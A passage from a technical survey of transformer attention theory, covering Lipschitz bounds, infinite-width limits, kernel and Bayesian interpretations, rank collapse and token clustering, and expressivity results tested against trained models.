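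The importance of the missing global constant is open to dispute. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that bounding the inputs is no significant limitation in practice, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. Kim and colleagues warn that training may become unstable when some vectors are near zero and others are large. As a remedy, they propose using the same matrix for queries and keys and computing scores from the squared distance between them instead of the dot product. In the example above, the tokens at 10 and −10 would then get almost no weight from the token at 0, and moving that token to 0.1 would hardly matter. Both teams proved that this kind of attention has a constant that holds for token vectors of any size, although the constant grows slowly with the number of tokens.

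MLPs are not fully understood either. Kim's team notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an MLP or a convolutional network is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, and that the product bound can be loose. MLPs and attention therefore differ sharply when inputs are unbounded, but much less on the inputs that a trained network receives.

### Very wide attention layers

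With random initial weights, each output of a very wide MLP is a sum of many nearly independent terms. As the width grows, the outputs therefore approach a Gaussian process, in which the outputs for any set of inputs have a joint bell-shaped distribution. The theory of very wide MLPs, including the neural tangent kernel, relies on this result. Hron and colleagues explain why the usual proofs of it fail for attention.

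An attention head has an n × n table of scores for a text of n tokens, whatever the length *d* of its queries and keys. Dividing the scores by √*d* keeps them random even when *d* is large. Every coordinate of the head's output uses the same random attention weights, so the coordinates stay dependent on each other at any width.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose values are independent with variance 1, putting weight p on one and 1 − p on the other. For a given p, the output has variance p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 when p is 0 or 1 and 0.5 when p is a half. Since p is random, the output's distribution is a mixture of wide and narrow bell curves, which is not a bell curve. In a simulation at width 1,000, Hron's team found that the output of a single head was clearly not a bell curve, while the combined output of 100 heads was close to one. They proved that the Gaussian limit returns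 when the number of heads also goes to infinity, because summing the heads averages over many independent sets of weights.

Greg Yang had earlier proposed dividing the scores by *d* instead of √*d*, which gives a Gaussian limit even with one head. But the scores then shrink toward zero as *d* grows. At *d* = 10,000 a typical score is 0.01, so all tokens get almost equal weight. Starting with identical query and key matrices avoids this. Even so, Hron's team proved that no choice of weights under Yang's scaling reproduces the limit of a convolutional layer, while the standard scaling allows it.

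Real models such as BERT have only a few heads per layer. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) derives the exact limit for a fixed number of heads with the standard scaling, but only for one layer. The limit is not Gaussian, though it becomes Gaussian when the attention scores are held fixed, and finite-width simulations match it. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026), which studies how closely finite networks follow their infinite limits, still uses the scaling by *d* and notes that the standard scaling needs a different kind of theorem.

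Infinite-width theory does extend to attention, but it allows more than one limit and captures little of what makes attention useful. In tests by Hron and colleagues, infinitely wide networks with attention classified 80.7 per cent of small photographs correctly, compared with 80.4 per cent for a simpler local averaging method. On film reviews they reached 86.1 per cent, against 85.8 per cent without attention, while the best trained systems at the time reached 97.4 per cent.

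### Deriving attention from a symmetry

Ma and Ying (2022), in *Why Self-Attention Is Natural for Sequence-to-Sequence Problems?*, give the closest counterpart for attention to the shift argument for convolution. They consider rotations and reflections of the space of token vectors. The numbering of the coordinates is arbitrary, so a text's meaning should depend on how its vectors lie relative to each other, not on their absolute directions.

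Write the token vectors as the columns of X, and suppose a function f satisfies f(RX) = R f(X) for every rotation or reflection R. Then it must have the form

f(X) = X g(XᵀX)

If an output vector had a part perpendicular to all the input vectors, a reflection could flip that part without moving any input. The output would have to change while the input stayed the same, which is impossible. So every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights can depend only on the dot products in XᵀX, because these determine the inputs up to a rotation or reflection. This looks a lot like attention, and the argument does not require f to be linear.

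Ma and Ying show, however, that real tasks do not have this symmetry. For example, a function may map "2+1" to "3". Swapping the coordinates for "+" and "−" is a reflection that turns "2+1" into "2−1" but does not change the vector for "3". Under the symmetry, the function would therefore have to return "3" for "2−1" as well. Ma and Ying fix this by adding a second input, Z, which represents knowledge of the language as vectors in the same space. The symmetry then applies only when X and Z are rotated together. In a trained network, Z corresponds to the query and key matrices.

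The theorem allows a longer formula, with two arbitrary functions of XᵀX, ZᵀX and ZᵀZ. Ma and Ying shorten it to X g(ZᵀX) by keeping the parts they consider most informative. They argue that g must handle texts of any length with a fixed number of parameters, and that a quadratic expression followed by a nonlinear function is one of the simplest ways to do this. Scores computed from dot products of queries and keys have this form.

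The shift argument for convolution leaves only the filter's weights undetermined, but the argument for attention leaves a whole function undetermined. It doesn't single out softmax or derive the value matrix or the residual connection. Several of its steps rely on judgements about what is simple or informative rather than on deduction. The argument makes dot products and weighted sums look natural, but it gives no reason to expect softmax attention to outperform other operations of the same form.

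### Attention as a kernel smoother

The 1964 estimator that Vuckovic and colleagues identified as an ancestor of attention is a kernel smoother. To predict a value at the point q from known pairs (kⱼ, vⱼ), it computes

Σⱼ κ(q, kⱼ)vⱼ / Σⱼ κ(q, kⱼ)

where the kernel κ measures similarity. With κ(q, k) = exp(q·k/√*d*), this is exactly the attention formula.

The statistical theory of kernel smoothers does not carry over to attention, even though the two match in form. That theory typically assumes that the known input-output pairs are noisy samples of one fixed function, and it describes how the error shrinks as samples accumulate. In a transformer, the pairs are keys and values computed with learned weights, and the tokens of a sentence are not repeated measurements of the same thing. Most smoothers also give more weight to nearer points, whereas attention's dot product can give more weight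 to a distant key because its vector is long.

The kernel view is still useful for engineering. Standard attention compares every query with every key, so 10,000 tokens require 100 million comparisons. If some function φ satisfies κ(q, k) ≈ φ(q)·φ(k), the network can add up the products of φ(kⱼ) and vⱼ once and reuse the total for every query, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) surveys faster methods that use kernels, along with many others. A close approximation of the kernel should give nearly the same output, and anyone can check this. But the kernel view doesn't predict which queries, keys and values training will produce.

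### Attention as a maximum-entropy solution

Vuckovic and colleagues also proved that, among all weights that produce a given average of some feature, softmax attention weights have the greatest entropy, meaning they are the most evenly spread.

In the worked example near the start, token A had scores of 0, 1 and 1 and weights of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, so its average score was 0.80. Weights of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 would give the same average. The softmax weights are the most even of all the weights with that average, because they give the two equally good matches equal weight.

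Whatever scores an attention head produces, its softmax weights have the greatest entropy of any weights with the same average score. Vuckovic's team called this property "not particularly surprising", since it is a standard fact about softmax. Because the property holds for any scores, it rules nothing out. A prediction would require knowing the average score before looking at the weights, and the theorem does not provide that average.

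In *Hierarchical Self-Attention*, Amizadeh, Abdali and colleagues (2025) use a different entropy argument, which starts from the uncertainty that remains about the queries once the keys are known. They choose an energy function and show that one step of gradient descent on an upper bound for this uncertainty gives softmax attention with a residual connection. The match is imperfect because the derived form initially has no separate value matrix, leaves each token out of its own average, and normalises at a different point.

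The energy function was chosen to give this result, so the derivation is weak evidence about why attention works. But Amizadeh's team then changed the energy function to suit data with several levels, such as a website made of pages that contain text and images. This gave them a new form of attention in which groups of tokens share a weight. When they put it into transformers already trained with ordinary attention, it greatly reduced the computation in the attention layers, with a small loss of accuracy and no retraining.

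### Attention as a Bayesian posterior mean

Attention also resembles Bayesian inference, which starts with prior probabilities for several hypotheses and updates them using evidence. In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Fouad Chedid builds on work by Gabbur and colleagues to explain when the two match exactly.

Suppose that one token in the text is the source of the information that a query seeks, but nobody knows which. If token j is the source, the query is a random vector from a Gaussian distribution centred on the key kⱼ, with variance √*d* in each coordinate. The logarithm of the query's probability density is then, apart from terms that are the same for every token,

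q·kⱼ/√*d* − |kⱼ|²/(2√*d*)

The first term is the attention score. The second penalises long keys, which ordinary attention does not do. Chedid cancels this penalty with a prior proportional to exp(|kⱼ|²/(2√*d*)), so the probability that token j is the source exactly equals its attention weight. If each value vector is the average of what its token would supply, the head's output is the posterior mean, the estimate of the information that minimises expected squared error.

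The prior is the weak point. With *d* = 64, a key whose squared length is 96 has a prior probability more than seven times that of a key whose squared length is 64. Longer keys get a higher prior only because this cancels the unwanted term. And because a suitable prior exists for any set of keys, no attention weights could contradict the model.

Fixing the prior in advance would make the model testable. For example, if the prior makes all tokens equally probable, standard attention agrees with Bayes' rule only when all the key vectors have the same length. Researchers could check whether the key vectors in trained heads have roughly equal lengths.

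Even an exact posterior mean does not guarantee good predictions of the next token. Chedid gives the example of two equally likely values, −1 and 1, followed by a step that squares its input. Averaging before squaring gives 0, while averaging after squaring gives 1. A transformer averages first, so its later layers may not receive information that the prediction depends on. Suppose two texts are equally common. After the first, token A has a probability of 0.9 and token B has a probability of 0.1, and after the second, these probabilities are reversed. If the network produces the same vector for both texts, its best prediction is 0.5 for each token.

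Chedid does not claim that trained heads satisfy the model's assumptions, and notes that neither a network's weights nor its predictions are enough to determine what its heads represent. No one has proved, either, that training on a finite amount of text produces vectors that keep the information needed to predict the next token, or later layers that use that information correctly.

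## What repeated attention does to token vectors

An attention head outputs averages, and BERT-base stacks twelve layers of heads, so most of its layers average vectors that are already averages. This repeated averaging makes the token vectors more and more alike unless something counteracts it.

The worked example near the start gives a sense of the speed. Its attention weights were (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) for token A, (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) for B and (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) for C. Suppose the tokens are now just the numbers 0, 10 and 20, and every layer replaces each token with its average under these same weights:

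| Layers applied | A | B | C | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 11.75 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 11.70 | 11.62 | 11.68 | 0.08 |

The gap shrinks because the weights overlap. A and B both put at least 0.20 on A, 0.20 on B and 0.40 on C, so their weights overlap by 0.80, and the other pairs overlap slightly more. Only the remaining 0.20 can make two new values differ, so each layer cuts the largest gap to a fifth of its previous size or less.

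### Rank collapse

Real attention recomputes its weights in every layer, which speeds up the collapse once the tokens are close together. If all token vectors lie within about g of one another, the attention weights of two tokens differ by only about g², because a small difference between queries multiplies a small difference between keys. The weights average values that are also about g apart, so the outputs differ by only about g³. For two tokens that are single numbers, with query, key and value matrices all equal to 1, one layer reduces a gap of g to at most g³/4. A gap of 1 becomes at most 0.25 after one layer, 0.004 after two and 0.000000015 after three.

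Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a general version. For L attention layers with H heads each, and no residual connections or MLPs, they showed that

r(L) ≤ (4βH/√*d*)^((3^L − 1)/2) · r(0)^(3^L)

Here r measures how far the token vectors are from being identical, *d* is the length of a query, and β limits the size of the weight matrices. The number of layers appears in the exponent of an exponent, so the paper calls the convergence doubly exponential. Researchers call this convergence rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

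The bound guarantees collapse only if 4βH is less than √*d* and the token vectors start close together. With BERT-base's 12 heads per layer and 64-dimensional queries, β would have to be below 1/6. Dong and colleagues consider the condition pessimistic, since they saw widespread collapse in practice.

### Paths through the heads

The proof splits the network into paths. Each head multiplies the matrix of token vectors X by its attention weights P on the left, which mixes tokens, and by its value and output matrices, combined as W, on the right, which changes each token separately. A layer adds up its heads. Apart from a constant vector, the output is therefore a sum over every way of choosing one head per layer:

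Σ (P_L ⋯ P₁) X (W₁ ⋯ W_L)

A product of attention matrices is also a matrix of averages, so each path through one head per layer acts like a deep single-head network and collapses. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 9 trillion paths, but adding them up doesn't help because each one has collapsed.

A residual connection lets a path skip a layer, so the same network also has 9,504 paths of length 2, 144 of length 1, and one of length 0, which carries the input through unchanged. Dong's team suggest that these short paths prevent the collapse. They proved only the weaker result that, for infinitely many settings of the weights, the differences between tokens never shrink, however deep the network is. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention does nothing. They left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

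An MLP that stretches differences more can also slow the collapse, because the bound multiplies the factor in brackets by the MLP's Lipschitz constant.

The team tested this on BERT and two related language models, ALBERT and XLNet, using 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the token vectors in all three models quickly became nearly identical, both before and after training. Keeping the MLPs made little difference, but this is weak evidence about MLPs because without residual connections they receive inputs very unlike those they were trained on.

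Dong and colleagues also trained small transformers to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the outermost points of a set, and then computed answers from paths of one length at a time. Paths of length 1 reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. That somewhat overstates the result, because the attention weights on a short path still depend on how all the earlier layers changed the token vectors.

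### When residual connections prevent collapse

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that repeated attention with a residual connection may or may not make token vectors more alike, depending on the value and output matrices. They assumed that every layer has the same attention weights and the same matrices, with no MLP.

In the three-token example, any set of token values splits into a part that all the tokens share and two patterns of differences. Averaging multiplies the shared part by 1 and the two patterns by 0.1 and −0.2. If the value and output matrices together multiply by v, a layer with a residual connection multiplies the three parts by 1 + v, 1 + 0.1v and 1 − 0.2v. For v = 1 these factors are 2, 1.1 and 0.8, so the shared part soon becomes much larger than the differences. For v = −1 they are 0, 0.9 and 1.2,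 so the shared part vanishes and one pattern of differences grows.

When the tokens are vectors, the rank can still fall to one in the second case, because every token vector approaches a multiple of the same vector. But the multiples differ, so the tokens remain distinguishable, which makes this kind of rank collapse a milder problem than all tokens becoming the same.

### Tokens as particles

Vuckovic and colleagues had already described attention as a system of interacting particles. The token vectors are the particles' positions, the layers are steps in time, and each particle's movement depends on where all the others are.

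Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, simplified this picture enough to prove what happens in the long run. Their main model has one head and no MLP. The query, key and value matrices are the identity in every layer, and time runs continuously. Every token vector has length 1, as a stand-in for layer normalisation, so the tokens move on the surface of a sphere. Each token heads towards

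Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

as far as the sphere allows. The number β, unrelated to the one in Dong's bound, controls how strongly tokens favour similar tokens. At β = 0 they weight all tokens equally.

In three or more dimensions, all the tokens converge to a single point for every β ≥ 0 and almost every starting position. The proof, which builds on earlier work on synchronisation, tracks the sum of exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs. This sum rises as the tokens move, and it peaks only when they all coincide. The tokens could also come to rest at saddle points, but almost no starting position leads to one.

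Convergence can take a very long time. If two tokens start at right angles, the cosine of the angle between them initially rises at a rate of 2/(e^β + 1). The rate is 0.54 for β = 1 but only 0.0007 for β = 8, because at β = 8 nearly all of each token's attention weight is on itself.

*Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) proves that tokens starting in well-separated groups merge within their groups, and that the resulting clusters stay separate for a time that grows exponentially with β. In a simulation with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two clusters formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356. If one layer counts as one unit of time, BERT-base stops at time 12. The temporary clusters are therefore more relevant to real networks than the final collapse.

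Geshkovski and colleagues had to assume that the groups were well separated from the start. This is rarely true when many tokens are placed at random on a circle, yet simulations still show long-lived clusters. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) surveys later findings on how these clusters evolve. When β is very large, the two closest clusters merge while the others hardly move, and then the process repeats.

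The value matrix also affects the shape of the clusters. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier model that leaves out normalisation and instead rescales the vectors to stop them growing without limit. If the value matrix has a single largest eigenvalue that is positive, and the queries and keys meet a further condition, the tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes. Tokens on the same hyperplane agree in one direction but can differ in all the others, so they can still hold a lot of information.

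### Random weights, left-to-right attention and very many tokens

Few transformers use the same matrices in every layer, although ALBERT does. In *Homogenized Transformers*, Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) gave every layer and head its own independent random weights and found that clustering can still occur. Sharp attention slows clustering. If each of n tokens puts nearly all its weight on one token, effectively at random, any two attend to the same token with probability of about 1/n. In a long text, they therefore rarely receive the same update.

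Independent random weights describe a network only before training, because training makes the layers depend on one another. Koubbi and colleagues expect that MLPs with random weights would fit into the same framework, adding either a steady drift or more noise. Trained MLPs could behave quite differently.

In today's language models, each token attends only to earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens also gather into a single cluster under this kind of attention, and it needs weaker assumptions than the two-directional theorems. In simulations, though, the tokens usually form several clusters and stay in them for a very long time. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) analyses a case in which the tokens settle at two opposite points. The argument proceeds one token at a time. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones,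 so once the earlier tokens have settled, they largely determine where the next one goes.

For very long texts, mathematicians replace the tokens with a continuous distribution. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the theorems for finitely many tokens do not carry over automatically, because the known approximations are not uniform in time. According to Rigollet, a distribution that starts off-centre still collapses quickly to a point if β is small enough, but for large β some examples on the circle may end in several clusters.

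### Measurements in trained models

ALBERT fits the theory best. When Geshkovski and colleagues tested it on one paragraph from Wikipedia, the cosines between token vectors moved steadily towards 1 over 24 layers, and closer still when the model ran for 48 layers. But ALBERT repeats the same weights in every layer, as the theorems assume, and one paragraph is a small sample.

Results for other models are mixed. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium and several vision transformers, some token vectors end up pointing in the same direction while others do not. Dovonon and colleagues found that token vectors grew more alike with depth in vision models trained on a large set of photographs, but less alike in a small vision model trained on another set. In a BERT-type model, the similarity rose and fell with depth.

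In five Llama models, *OrthoRank* (2025) found that tokens became steadily more similar to the first token, but showed no consistent trend relative to the token at position 50. This doesn't look like general clustering. The first token has a special role in such models because many heads give it most of their attention weight. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this pattern slows the mixing of the other tokens.

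### Design choices and language

Residual connections are the clearest example of a design choice this theory helps explain. Vaswani's team adopted them from image networks, where they make training easier, and avoiding rank collapse is a second reason to keep them.

The placement of layer normalisation also affects how quickly token vectors align. BERT normalises each token vector after adding the attention output, whereas GPT and Llama models normalise the input to attention and let the token vectors grow longer. Rigollet compares the two in a model where every pair of tokens has the same cosine ρ. Eventually, 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t) with BERT's arrangement and like 1/t² with the other. Between times 10 and 20, 1 − ρ falls by a factor of about 500 million at the first rate and 4 at the second. The second rate is slower because an update of the same size turns a longer vector less. Dong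 and colleagues' argument that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse concerned attention without residual connections.

The theory also suggests that increasing β in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, n, can prevent attention from making all the outputs nearly the same in long texts. Suppose there are 10,000 tokens, every pair has a cosine of 0.5, and β is 5. A token's exponentiated score is 148 for itself and 12 for each of the others, for a total of about 122,000. Its weight on itself is therefore only 0.1 per cent, and all the outputs are nearly the same average. That weight rises to half when β = 2 log n, or 18.4 in this example. If β stays at this threshold as n grows, one layer raises the cosine between tokens from 0.5 to 0.8. With a smaller multiple of log n, the cosine goes to 1, and with a larger one it stays at 0.5 because each token attends almost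 only to itself. Several long-context systems, including Qwen, already scale attention logarithmically.

None of this determines which tokens should cluster. With identity matrices, tokens move most strongly toward those that already resemble them, and in the sentence about the keys to the cabinet, nothing makes "are" resemble its subject. Geshkovski's team suggest that the final clusters could represent a few plausible next words, but they don't test this on a trained language model. Their main model also has no position vectors, so word order doesn't affect the clusters.

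## What attention layers can compute, and how well theory predicts it

The clustering theorems describe transformers with simple or random matrices. Other theorems allow any matrices and describe what a transformer can compute with well-chosen parameters.

### Universal approximation

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved for transformers roughly what Cybenko proved for MLPs. For any continuous function that turns n token vectors from a bounded region into n new ones, and for any tolerance, some transformer with learned position vectors approximates the function with an average error below that tolerance. Each block needs just two heads, whose queries, keys and values are single numbers, and an MLP with four hidden units. Only the number of blocks has to grow as the tolerance shrinks. Without position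 vectors, the theorem covers only functions for which reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way.

An MLP acts on each token separately, so it can treat "I" differently in "I am happy" and "I am Bob" only if attention has already made the two vectors for "I" different. In their proof, Yun and colleagues therefore round the inputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible texts, and look for a map that gives every token in every text a unique number. Plain averaging does not do this, because a text made of the numbers 1 and 5 has the same average as one made of 2 and 4. They prove that a stack of attention layers can do it for almost every text on the grid, apart from reorderings of the same tokens, which the position vectors distinguish. The MLPs then turn each number into the required output.

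With grid spacing δ and token vectors of length *d*, the construction uses δ^(−*d*) + 1 attention layers. For a spacing of 0.1, that is 101 layers when *d* = 2 and about 10 billion when *d* = 10. BERT-base has only 12 layers and vectors of length 768, so we can learn very little about it from the theorem.

### How many heads a task needs

Universal approximation also gives no guidance on design choices such as the number of attention heads. Large models often have 32, 64 or 128 heads per layer, a choice that Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe as largely heuristic in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*.

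Suppose the input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the target is the largest plus the smallest. One head can put nearly all its weight on the largest number and another on the smallest, and the MLP can then add the two. A single head has to encode information about both numbers in one short vector.

Yu and colleagues turned this into a theorem about transformers with one layer. Their targets combine D features, each of which is the minimum of some function over at least a quarter of the tokens. With D heads, the number of parameters needed for an error of ε grows at most like 1/ε^γ, where γ does not depend on the number of tokens T. With only s heads, where s is less than D, and vectors of length n in each head, it grows at least like 1/ε^k, where

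k = (T/4 − s − D + 1) / ((n + 1)s + 1) − 1

For two features, one head, n = 2 and 128 tokens, k is 6.5, so the bound rises about ninetyfold each time the permitted error halves. With 1,024 tokens, k is 62.5. A single head can avoid this growth if its vectors are at least as long as the whole input. Each token then has its own coordinates, so averaging loses no information and the MLP can compute the output from the average. This is impractical for long texts.

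In an experiment with a target made of four maxima, error grew with input length when the model had fewer than four heads, but not when it had four or more. Yu and colleagues saw similar changes at about 12 heads in a two-layer transformer that matched passages to search queries, and at about 10 in a four-layer image classifier. These results are weaker evidence because nobody knew beforehand how many features the two real tasks have, and the theorem covers only one layer.

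### One model for every length

All these theorems fix the number of tokens. At a fixed length, a large enough network can store the answer to every input. For 8-bit strings, that is only 256 answers. Some theorists therefore ask which tasks a single model of fixed size can solve at every length. Such a model needs a general procedure, because a stored table can't cover inputs of every length.

What theory says attention layers can compute depends on how it treats the attention weights. Hard attention puts all of a head's weight on the token with the highest score, and uniform attention gives every token the same weight. Soft attention is the ordinary softmax, which is uniform when all scores are equal and nearly hard when one is far above the rest. Assuming hard attention turns the network into a discrete machine, which is much easier to analyse. The assumption also has some empirical support,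 as *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) cites studies in which trained heads often concentrated on one or a few tokens.

Majority is the task of deciding whether at least half the bits in a string are 1s. Uniform attention makes this easy because, if each bit is its own value, the head outputs the average of the bits. For the string 1 0 1 1 0, the output is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.6, and the MLP checks whether this is at least 0.5. The same parameters work at every length, but longer strings require more precise numbers because the margin shrinks. For 501 ones among 1,001 bits, the output is about 0.5005.

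Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even. Evaluating "not not not true" is the same problem. A machine with one bit of memory can solve it by reading from left to right and flipping its bit at every 1. Hahn proved that no transformer with hard attention can solve parity for inputs of every length.

The proof fixes a few input bits so that the heads attend to them. Suppose a head scores 1s above 0s and picks the earliest token in a tie. If the first bit is a 1, the head attends to it whatever the other bits are. Hahn extends this idea layer by layer. For any hard-attention transformer, 10 per cent of the bits can be fixed so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining free bits, where c does not grow with the length of the string. In a long enough string, flipping some free bit therefore changes the parity but not the output.

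The argument also rules out majority, because fixing a tenth of the bits does not determine which value is more common. It doesn't rule out checking that a string contains only 1s, because a head can attend to a 0 if there is one, and a single 0 makes the answer no.

This proof doesn't cover soft attention, which has a related problem. In a string of 1,000 bits, flipping one bit changes a uniform average by only 0.001. Hahn showed that on tasks where a single bit can change the answer, a soft-attention transformer becomes less confident as strings get longer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then constructed a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. This is consistent with Hahn's result because an answer can be on the right side of a threshold by a tiny margin. Chiang and Cholak also used layer normalisation, which can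 magnify small differences, to make their transformer as confident as they liked.

### Seven theories

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories that classify tasks as easy or hard for transformers in general.

The star-free theory is based on the theorem about hard attention described near the start. Under this theory, only star-free languages count as easy, so majority and parity both count as hard.

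Two theories come from the study of Boolean circuits, which combine bits through gates. AC⁰ is the class of tasks that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Hard-attention transformers that attend in both directions can only do tasks in AC⁰, which excludes majority and parity. TC⁰, which includes both, also allows gates that check whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Circuits with these gates can simulate soft attention, so soft-attention transformers cannot do anything outside TC⁰.

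The upper bound on what the network can compute depends on numerical precision. The TC⁰ result allows the number of digits to grow with the logarithm of the input length. If the network rounds every operation to a fixed number of digits, it can compute only functions in AC⁰, because in long strings rounding erases the small differences needed to compute majority.

In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, Li and Cotterell (2026) study fixed-precision networks without position vectors. If every head attends to all earlier tokens, the network can detect whether something occurred anywhere earlier, but not whether it occurred immediately before, or whether a string ends in a particular symbol. Adding heads that attend only to a short window of preceding tokens fixes this and strictly enlarges the set of tasks the network can do. Engineers usually adopt short windows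 to save computation, and had noticed that quality sometimes improved too, but had no good explanation. In Li and Cotterell's experiments, models with both kinds of head did better on longer strings and predicted ordinary text better. Adding position information didn't make up for the lack of short windows.

C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs translate directly into left-to-right transformers with uniform attention. It can move information between tokens only by counting how many tokens so far have a given property. This is enough to check whether brackets of one type are balanced. In (()()), the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The string is balanced because the difference never falls below 0 and ends at 0. C-RASP cannot compute parity, check two types of bracket nested to any depth, or find a token by its content.

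Massively parallel computation treats tokens as machines that exchange messages and attention layers as rounds of communication. A task counts as easy if machines, each with much less memory than the input would take up, can solve it in a fixed number of rounds. Between rounds, each machine can do unlimited computation, which is far more than an MLP can do.

BAPO, short for bounded attention prefix oracle, measures how much information has to pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. The later part receives a summary with a fixed number of bits, plus a fixed number of selected tokens. Parity is easy under this theory because one bit records whether the earlier part had an odd number of 1s. Majority is hard because it requires a count of the 1s. After 500 bits there are 501 possible counts, which take 9 bits to record, and longer texts need still more. No theorem connects BAPO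 to actual transformers.

The sensitivity theory is the only one of the seven that concerns learnability. A function's sensitivity is the average number of bits in a random input that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Flipping any bit changes parity, but majority on 101 bits has a sensitivity of about 8, because a flip matters only when the vote is almost tied. Hahn and Rofin proved that when sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, the parameter settings that compute the function are isolated and sharp, so a slight change to the parameters spoils them. This should make them hard to find in training. The theory covers only functions of uniformly random bits.

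### The test

Altabaa and colleagues tested these theories on 19 tasks, and proved new results where a theory made no prediction yet. Some tasks apply a simple rule to a whole string of bits, such as majority, parity, or checking whether all of them are 1s. Others involve looking up symbols at positions given in the input, or combining a few bits at fixed positions that the model has to discover during training. The rest are binary addition, four bracket tasks, three versions of the induction task, and three questions about graphs.

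They rescaled accuracy on most tasks so that the best constant guess scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, and set the pass mark at 90. For parity this means getting 95 per cent of answers right. They then ran three experiments:

- They trained a four-layer, left-to-right transformer from scratch on inputs of one size, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. Sizes ranged from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 training examples. A task counted as easy if at least one of five runs passed at size 256 with some amount of data.
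- They trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position, which makes 27 configurations. A task counted as easy if a single trained model passed at every size.
- They gave the tasks in plain English, with three solved examples, to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They switched reasoning off, so the models had to answer without working through intermediate steps. A task counted as easy if any of the five passed at size 128.

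The table shows how many predictions matched the results. The last row gives the score of a rule that calls every task hard.

| Theory | Tasks predicted easy | Same size | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 7 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 8 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
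| TC⁰ | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Massively parallel computation | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 0 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP did best of the theories that cover every task, but the test favours theories that often predict failure. In the first experiment, the transformers failed 11 of the 19 tasks, so always predicting failure would have beaten both TC⁰ and massively parallel computation, and on the pretrained models it would have beaten every theory. C-RASP's score of 13 out of 16 on longer inputs is more impressive, since always predicting failure would have scored 10.

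The low score for TC⁰ is partly a result of the grading. TC⁰ is an upper bound, so it can only rule tasks out. It rules out two of the graph tasks if some widely held conjectures about circuits are true, and the transformers failed both. All nine of its errors in the first experiment were tasks it left open, which the test counted as predictions of success.

A transformer may also fail to learn a task that it is able to perform. The model in the first experiment failed to learn to tell whether a graph contains a particular edge, as C-RASP and the star-free theory predicted. Altabaa and colleagues then moved the question in front of the list of edges and told the model, during training, whether each edge was the right one. The model passed at every size except 128, where it narrowly failed. The first result, which had counted as a correct prediction for both theories, was therefore a failure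 of training.

### Majority and induction

Small transformers learned to compute majority, and they computed it correctly even on strings eight times as long as those in training. The star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO models all implied that they would fail. Each assumes hard attention, which cannot average over a whole string as soft attention does in the worked example.

C-RASP wrongly predicted that transformers would fail at one-hop induction, in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and returns the symbol after it. In the string b d a b c a, the previous a is third, so the answer is b. The two-hop version repeats the search from that b, finds the b at the start and returns d. C-RASP was the only theory to predict failure with one hop, because it cannot look tokens up by content. Small transformers learned the one-hop task, and in 5 of the 27 configurations they extended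 it to size 256. The pair of heads described near the start does the same one-hop lookup in trained language models.

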